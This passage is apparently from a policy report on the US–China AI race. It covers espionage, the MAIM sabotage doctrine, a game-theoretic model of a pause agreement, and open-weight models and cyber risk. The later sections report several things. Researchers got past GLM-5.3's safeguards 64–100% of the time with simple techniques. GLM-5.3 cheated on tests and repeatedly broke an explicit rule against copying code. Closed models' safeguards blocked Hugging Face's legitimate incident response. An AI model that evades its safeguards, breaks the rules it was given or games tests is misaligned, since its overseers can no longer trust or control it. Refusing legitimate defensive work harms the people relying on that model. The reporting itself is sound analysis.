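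In Gan's model, doubling a follower's research compute makes its own research about 41% faster. But that research supplies only about 19% of its progress at first, so its overall progress speeds up by about 8%. Making imitation 10% more effective would help as much. A follower that learns mostly from the leader may therefore gain more at first from better spying than from more chips. The 19% share comes from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements, and the comparison changes as the follower gets closer and has less to copy.

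Espionage is also cheap, and Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach the most advanced AI first, copying what it could, and trying to put the results to better use. A government with this plan has a good reason not to attack American laboratories, because they are the source of the ideas it wants to copy.

A country that plans to catch up by copying depends on the leader. It can't overtake by copying alone, and the leader may improve its security just as its discoveries become most valuable. A crash programme is more expensive and more likely to provoke the rival or cause an accident, but it leaves the country with its own researchers and data centres.

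### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government that is behind can also try to hold the leader back. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner complete dominance.

The main trigger for intervention would be AI research with no people involved, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". Other states would have reason to stop such a project because a rival that kept control of the result might dominate them, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. They would begin with warnings and covert hacking to spoil training runs, and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If each government expected this response, it might decide not to start such a project.

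Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that sabotage is practical because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They also say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. In their view, governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, limits and inspections first.

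The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, though, the attack comes before the rival has the dangerous system. Wildeford compares the two doctrines in detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer such objections by arguing that sabotage can work without retaliation, or even proof of who carried it out, because a ruined training run delays the project whoever ruined it.

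### Would the threat work?

A government can't enforce a limit on its rival's AI if it can't tell when the rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says any such scheme assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of progress, and that interrupting it would prevent AI from becoming smarter than people.

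According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the scheme would also require AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A company that protected itself properly against Chinese spies would remove one of the conditions for deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested where that limit lies. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a failed power grid is obvious, while a government could easily mistake ordinary AI research for the start of a recursion. Spies would have to judge secret models, and even researchers with free access to public ones still disagree about whether China is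 three months behind or seven.

Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Whether this is right depends on what else sabotage would destroy. Suppose success is worth 10 to a state, giving up is worth 0, and rivals stop 90% of attempts. If the state loses nothing else when it fails, an attempt is worth 1 on average, and the state goes ahead. If sabotage also destroys chips and buildings worth more than about 1.1, the average falls below 0, and the state is better off giving up. The threat could therefore deter a state that sees AI as one advantage among many, but probably not one that thinks its survival depends on winning.

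Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects could speed up the race if the threat fails to deter. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, so each side would have a reason to hurry. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He is most worried that each government would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough it couldn't clearly recognise, and might start a war by mistake.

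Supporters of MAIM are probably right that a large lead would tempt rivals to sabotage the leader. Their claim that this would produce a stable balance is much weaker. The two sides also disagree about how long rivals would have to act. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. If Abecassis is right, a government would have to attack well before the recursion began, on even less evidence.

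### Accepting second place

A nuclear power can tolerate a lag in AI better than talk of winning and losing suggests. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI won't let one nuclear power safely conquer another. A country whose rival had much better missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's cities in advance. It could also choose its plans by tossing coins, which no AI could predict. Fearon expects AI to change national security more by helping small groups make terrible weapons, a danger that rival governments share.

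A government that accepts second place can still protect itself. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to watch each other closely, to keep investing, and to protect their infrastructure so that neither could gain much from a surprise attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends preparing to survive the arrival of advanced AI, whoever builds it first. Both proposals are advice from RAND analysts to the United States, which is ahead, so they are weak evidence that a government in second place would stay calm.

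Protection is also expensive. Mueller notes that a government has to pay for most of it in advance, that extra security can slow its own research, and that an attacker can attack whatever remains unprotected. Resilience also does little for a country whose rival is already reading its secrets. But accepting a lag is the only response that doesn't make the leader feel more threatened, and a government can reverse that choice if the gap starts to grow quickly.

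### An agreement to pause

The remaining option is a bargain, but AI is hard to bargain over. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable.

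*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes a range of agreements that Amodei has suggested. The easiest would ban a few dangerous uses. Harder ones would require tests for severe risks, set up a global standards body, or limit how fast AI can improve itself. A general slowdown would be hardest, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. Amodei thinks an agreement needs either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would bring no overwhelming military advantage.

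Gan has worked out when two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause. In this game, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each can then keep its word or advance in secret. The payoffs, in arbitrary units and before the cost of monitoring, are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

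The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that they share control equally, worth 2 to each, if both pause or both race. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and development subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

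This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

Monitoring can change this if it catches a cheat early enough. Gan calls the time available the response window. For a follower that cheats, it is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader, less any delay before the leader can restart. If monitoring would detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and the window is *w* months, the chance of missing it is $e^{-mw}$. A cheat that escapes gets 3.2. One that is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other country restarts and the race resumes. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

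$$2.5 \ge 1.0 + 2.2e^{-mw}, \quad \text{which means} \quad m \ge \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

A shorter response window requires more monitoring. But monitoring at a rate of *m* detections a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while avoiding a race raises it by only 1.5. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, detections a month. At that rate, the agreement works only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

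### Why the agreement lasts 18.9 months

The follower starts with a 12-month window, so the agreement works at first. During the pause, the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could close the gap.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost to each country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
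|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The monitoring needed to prevent cheating then costs more than the countries gain from the pause, so neither would agree to pay for it.

How long the agreement would last depends heavily on the assumptions. The baseline is 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A two-month delay in restarting would shorten it to 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend it to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both. The baseline is also calculated on the assumption that a leader that cheats would need a full 12 months to gain a decisive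 lead, however many chips it had added. If more compute shortened that time, the agreement would last only 12.4 months.

Gan's standard for successful deterrence is low, because monitoring only has to make cheating unprofitable on average. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that meets this standard still gives a country that cheats a 68% chance of success. If both countries spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, the chance would still be 51%. A government that feared domination would be unlikely to accept those odds. The monitoring cost also excludes the secrets that inspectors might learn, which is Vaynman and Volpe's main concern.

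However, the game may exaggerate what cheating would achieve, because it treats overtaking the paused leader as a strategic victory. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the top of the capability scale first. The most important result is that a pause gets harder to police as compute grows, and the 18.9-month figure is only an illustration.

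### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants the United States to build a much larger lead before it bargains with China. Its *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the US government has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the US government has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has put AI to use faster than the United States, and cheap Chinese AI runs on Huawei and Alibaba data centres around the world.

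Anthropic presents the second scenario as a failure, and the lag in that scenario is close to today's three to seven months. So Anthropic considers a six-month lead too small for safety. It argues that a close race makes developers release models too early and makes governments afraid to regulate. It also thinks China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if the American lead were large.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He questions seven of Anthropic's assumptions, starting with its timetable. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away. Progress since then weakens his point, since Claude was leading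 a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, but Amodei still seems to have been too confident in the earlier dates.

Ding's argument about adoption is stronger. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread through economies and armed forces. He also doubts that China would be quicker than the United States, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate. But software can spread faster than electric motors did, especially where it needs no new equipment, so Anthropic's estimate of weeks could be right for hacking even if it is far too short for drones.

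The disagreement about timing affects the case for chip controls. The controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which matters little if the next two years decide everything. But if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, China might have that industry by then, and the United States would have lost its leverage.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, citing Armstrong and colleagues' finding that adding teams to a race can reduce the danger. This objection is weak because the finding concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. In the same model, a leader can be more cautious when its lead is larger, which supports Anthropic's position.

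A better objection is that a large lead could frighten China into doing something dangerous. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Supporters of MAIM expect the opposite, since a rival that was two years behind and losing ground might see sabotage as its last chance. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be stronger. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its argument deserves careful scrutiny, though it could still be right.

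### How large a lead is enough?

Qian argues that the United States will never feel far enough ahead to slow down. American models have kept their lead on Epoch AI's index, but each time someone proposes using some of that lead for safety, others point to another area in which China seems strong. Qian calls these arguments the "but China" bundle, which covers both the inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and its use, such as sales, open models and adoption.

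Many of the arguments that China has an advantage in AI are weak. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, though some well-known researchers have returned to China. The claim that China's size gives it more training data is also weak, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, the big Chinese platforms don't share their data, and companies in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

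Qian concludes that the problem is mainly psychological. If fear determines how large the lead should be, better measurements won't settle the question, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. Anthropic has at least named a figure of 12 to 24 months. But it describes the ideal lead as still growing, and *2028* doesn't say that the United States should slow down once it has that lead.

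In Gan's calculations, the lead needed for a pause to begin depends on how much compute the follower has. If the follower learned nothing from the leader, it would have to be at least 11.6 months behind with as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months with half as much, and 4.9 months with a quarter. These figures use the same invented payoffs as before.

A larger lead doesn't always help an agreement, either. It gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but it may also convince the leader that it would win a race. If the leader expected 60% of the control after a race instead of 50%, and a pause preserved that split, the follower would gain less from pausing. The agreement in Gan's example would then last 2.9 months instead of 18.9. Anthropic hopes that a commanding lead would persuade China to negotiate, but it overlooks this effect.

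### What Washington and Beijing say and do

American officials say both that the United States has a secure lead over China in AI and that it might lose the race, sometimes in the same week. In clips played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States wants to keep its lead, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Kumari, citing Reuters, reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

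China's public statements are milder. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together on the "development and governance of AI", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that in September the ministry said all parties could discuss AI in depth and "seek consensus". In both statements, China neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out. Mazarr adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, they may feel less pressure to act drastically than many Americans assume.

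The US and Chinese governments took a small practical step when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). At Trump's suggestion, the American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

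A channel like this could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. But *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, points out that the White House announcement gave no starting date and that the governments hadn't defined which incidents the channel would cover or what they would tell each other. The agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either inspect the other's data centres.

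In May, Bessent said he wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control, which is a narrower aim than a slowdown. Fearon thinks this is the danger that both countries have most reason to tackle together. An agreement on it wouldn't require either country to give up its position in the race. The wider competition continued, and seven weeks after the September summit, the United States extended its export controls to the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

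### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no company near the frontier, so they have to decide whose AI to use and on what terms, rather than whether to race or slow down. Kumari warns that if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a contest, other countries will have to live with rules they had little part in making. The November export controls, for example, restrict which customers a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore can serve, although neither country is a party to the dispute.

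The United States and China both want these countries as customers. The Trump administration promotes exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to models, and Anthropic supports this partly because it would keep Chinese suppliers out. In the company's bad scenario for 2028, Beijing gains influence over poorer countries because they run cheap Chinese models in Chinese-built data centres. The United States could likewise pressure a country whose hospitals, banks and ministries depend on models that run on American soil, even if that country trusts the present American government.

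For such a country, the supplier's terms can matter more than a six-month difference in quality. It needs to know whether the supplier can cut it off, change the model without its consent, raise the price or read its data. The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, even though it had other American companies to turn to. A smaller government with one foreign supplier could find switching much harder.

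Buying AI from both the United States and China reduces this dependence. Ding points out that the division into American and Chinese systems is less strict in practice than in policy papers. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot. But a government that relies on American protection may not be free to buy from China for its most sensitive work, and few of these countries have their own nuclear weapons to rely on instead.

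Several countries could instead build a frontier model together, but they would have to spend heavily for many years. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and Meta still trailed the leaders despite a larger budget. The countries would also have to compete for researchers, buy chips that the United States can refuse to sell, and agree on which government decides how to use the model.

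A less ambitious project might be worth more. France's Mistral was 20 months behind in August 2026, too far to compete for customers who want the best model. But a government could keep a model of that quality running if a foreign supplier withdrew, and the alternative would help it negotiate better terms.

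## When the rival is a model anyone can download

A country that can't build a frontier model can still download a good one. In August 2026, a French ministry with enough chips to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 could have been five months behind the American leaders, rather than 20 months behind with Mistral, without training anything. Every other trailing government and company could have done the same, so the ministry would have narrowed its gap with the leaders but gained no advantage over the others behind them.

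Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can remove its safeguards and pass on copies, which AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Moonshot could promise to use Kimi K3 only for peaceful purposes, but the promise wouldn't bind anyone else who has the model. A government that destroyed Moonshot's data centres would still leave every downloaded copy working.

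But a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. Users can adapt it to particular jobs, but a much more capable successor usually needs another large training run by a developer with a lot of chips. Governments can find such a developer and negotiate with it. An agreement to pause could stop open models from advancing, though it couldn't withdraw models that developers had already released.

### What free models do to paid ones

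Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, and most didn't pay to train it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, compares two models that had the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20.

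The difference in cost was still large in the summer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run as GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Kimi K3 cost about a third as much as Claude Fable 5, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

Chinese models, most of them open, have gained users quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, their share of the tokens that businesses used rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Their share of spending must be smaller. If they cost a quarter as much per token as other models on average, it would be only about 30%. OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together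 earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

RedMonk argues that most buyers care mainly about whether a model is good enough for their work. It takes the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough" and judges that open models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. If so, closed developers had that market to themselves for only five to eight months.

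A closed developer has to earn back most of a model's cost before an open model matches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an open model catches up, then nothing. The developer makes a $1 billion profit if open models are six months behind, but loses $500 million if they are three months behind. In practice some customers would stay, because closed models tend to be faster and make things up less often.

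### Why followers give their models away

A leader that publishes its weights gives its rivals a better model than their own. A follower gives away much less, because the leader already has a better model. A follower also has more trouble attracting users, and a free download helps with that.

Luong describes two loops in China's strategy. In the first, cheap open models attract users, who adapt and improve them, which attracts more users. By March 2026 there were more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. In the second, factories, delivery networks and robots use the models and produce data for training better ones. American chip controls do little to slow this loop, because it depends more on China's factories than on the newest chips. But the second loop is still mostly a forecast, and Luong says only that its data may become an advantage that American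 companies can't easily copy.

Luong doesn't settle whether China chose openness or a chip shortage forced it to. Moonshot's experience suggests that the shortage matters a lot. Three days after launching Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough compute to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights lets companies with spare chips serve the customers Moonshot has to turn away. Moonshot may earn little from those customers, but it couldn't have served them anyway.

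Other companies make money from something they sell alongside the model. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business, and Nvidia's open models encourage people to buy its chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable business, but China supports its open developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

### Why some are turning to closed models

In the autumn of 2026, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Moonshot had already put stricter licence terms on Kimi K3 than on its predecessor, and Meta had kept Muse Spark closed. RedMonk suspects that part of the reason is that open models are hard to make money from. A company that gets close to the frontier also gives up more revenue by publishing the weights, because it could charge more for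 its model.

The Chinese government is also taking more control. On 16 October it proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of China's most advanced models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any of three tests: 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

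China's commerce ministry says its proposed export controls would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, so the proposal isn't a ban on open models. In August, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. The draft fits that description. Thorbecke says in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so.

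Foreign users can therefore rely on the copies they already have, but not on getting the next version. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that this creates uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

### How long defenders have

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, everyone will have that ability in roughly the time it takes open models to catch up. If the ability is hacking, defenders need to find flaws in important software, fix them and get users to install the fixes before an open model can find the same flaws.

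Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it didn't release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

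Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), supports part of Anthropic's assessment. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

In July the British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, shortly before its weights were due out. They ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do at most. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported these results:

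| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome, on a test of exploiting browser flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but ahead of GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps and was the strongest open model at cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded from these preliminary results that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

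Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the same browser test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They write that the defenders' head start lasted only four to five months from the April announcement.

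Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 wasn't quite as good as Mythos Preview. Barry found a cyber lag of six to seven months, which, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. So the head start was probably somewhat longer than Anthropic's post implies.

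### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's partners found far more flaws than anyone has shown to be fixed. A survey of some partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders can't tell how many were fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without listing every flaw in Anthropic's public ledger, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. One partner, Mozilla, reported fixing 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

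The public record for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, is much worse:

| Open-source flaws from Anthropic's scans | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Valid, distinct flaws in the public ledger | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the share at less than 0.5% because it compares the fixes with all possible flaws, most of which nobody had checked. The 4% figure may still be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

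Even so, fixes came slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 more since September. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws. By 2 November GLM-5.3 had been available for at least two months, so the head start ran out before most of these open-source flaws had a recorded fix.

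The usual timetable for making flaws public was also too slow for a head start of four or five months. Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, then waited another 45 days after a fix before publishing full details, up to 135 days in all. From January 2027, it will cut both periods to 30 days for serious flaws, or up to 60 days in all. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the company says another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

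A security fix doesn't protect users until they receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested six recent Firefox releases during the gap between Mozilla publishing its fixes and users receiving them. GLM-5.3 could exploit the flaws in that gap, using about $1,000 of compute.

Closed models now have another head start over open ones, in hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, however, that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration mistake made the task easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have similar abilities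 during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, that lag would end between January and March. The centre advises organisations to repair flaws within hours.

That date could come later, because Tencent and Moonshot both reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they released this autumn, and China's proposed controls also cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. But the delay would end if one careless developer released a strong enough model.

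### Was the danger exaggerated?

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April. The claim was based on GLM-5.3 having been available for over a month without much visible harm. A burst of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert still expects faster and more frequent attacks rather than a collapse, but concedes that "fine" may not be the right word.

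GLM-5.3's release can't show what would have happened in April, because by August Mozilla and the other partners had been repairing their software for four months. But thousands of reported open-source flaws were still unfixed in November and the harm was still limited, which strengthens Lambert's position. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. However, the security firm CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The evidence so far supports Lambert's forecast of a difficult period better than warnings of disaster, but a few months isn't long enough to settle the question.

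A head start also helps only when defenders have something to repair. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models to be capable of biological harm soon. Critics reply that making a biological weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software, which is a good reason to expect fewer attackers. But vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than software repairs, so a six-month head start would do much less to prepare people for a biological attack.

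### What openness is good for

Anyone can test an open model. Irregular could examine GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission, and it found that the model repeatedly broke an explicit rule against copying code from memory. METR, by contrast, needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's internal models.

Open models can also help defenders when closed ones block their requests. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company tried to use closed frontier models to respond, but their safeguards got in the way, so it used Z.ai's GLM instead. Anthropic has since expanded a programme that gives vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions, which should reduce this problem for organisations that qualify.

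The greatest benefit of a downloadable model may be independence from suppliers. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both for everyone. Fable 5 was on sale again by August, but a hospital or bank that depended on it would have had to find a replacement immediately. Neither a government nor the developer can switch off a model that runs on the customer's own machines. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* describes this kind of control as a selling point of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, whose models let businesses keep their data private.

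Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts only three American companies competing at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. In June, the food-delivery company Meituan released a model that was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of the month. But the largest open models are too big for most organisations to run, so data-centre owners gain some of the power. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

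These benefits are good reasons to publish most models, but weaker reasons to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability straight away. Its users would lose only a few months by waiting, and defenders could use that time to make repairs. Z.ai took a small step in this direction when it reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights.

### Falling behind a free model

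In August, three closed developers, Google, xAI and Meta, were slightly behind the open model Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index. None of them collapsed. Google and Meta could rely on their advertising revenue.

OpenAI or Anthropic would suffer much more, because they depend on charging for better models. If a free model overtook theirs, they could adapt and sell it, as long as its licence allowed this. They would then have roughly the best model available, but so would all their competitors. They would have to compete on reliability, customer support and the products around the model, probably at much lower prices. Investors who had valued them at nearly $1 trillion for their lead in AI would have to reconsider that valuation.

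If the best model were a Chinese one that anyone could download, US government agencies could run it on their own computers, so they wouldn't lack its abilities. But the government could no longer keep those abilities from anyone else, and the leading American companies, which keep their models closed, would have less money to develop the next one. Officials would also need to test the Chinese model carefully before trusting it with sensitive work, especially if it broke rules as GLM-5.3 did.

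Banning Chinese models wouldn't solve this. It would raise costs for American businesses and do nothing about copies held by foreign governments or criminals. In July the White House suggested it might stop American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week.

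The United States could instead publish better open models of its own. Luong warns that American companies could keep a narrow technical lead and still lose most of the world's users and their own influence over technical standards. Amazon Ergo already gives those users an American alternative. But China and every criminal with enough chips could also use an American open model that was better than the Chinese ones, and defenders would have less time to prepare.

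## What a lead can be spent on

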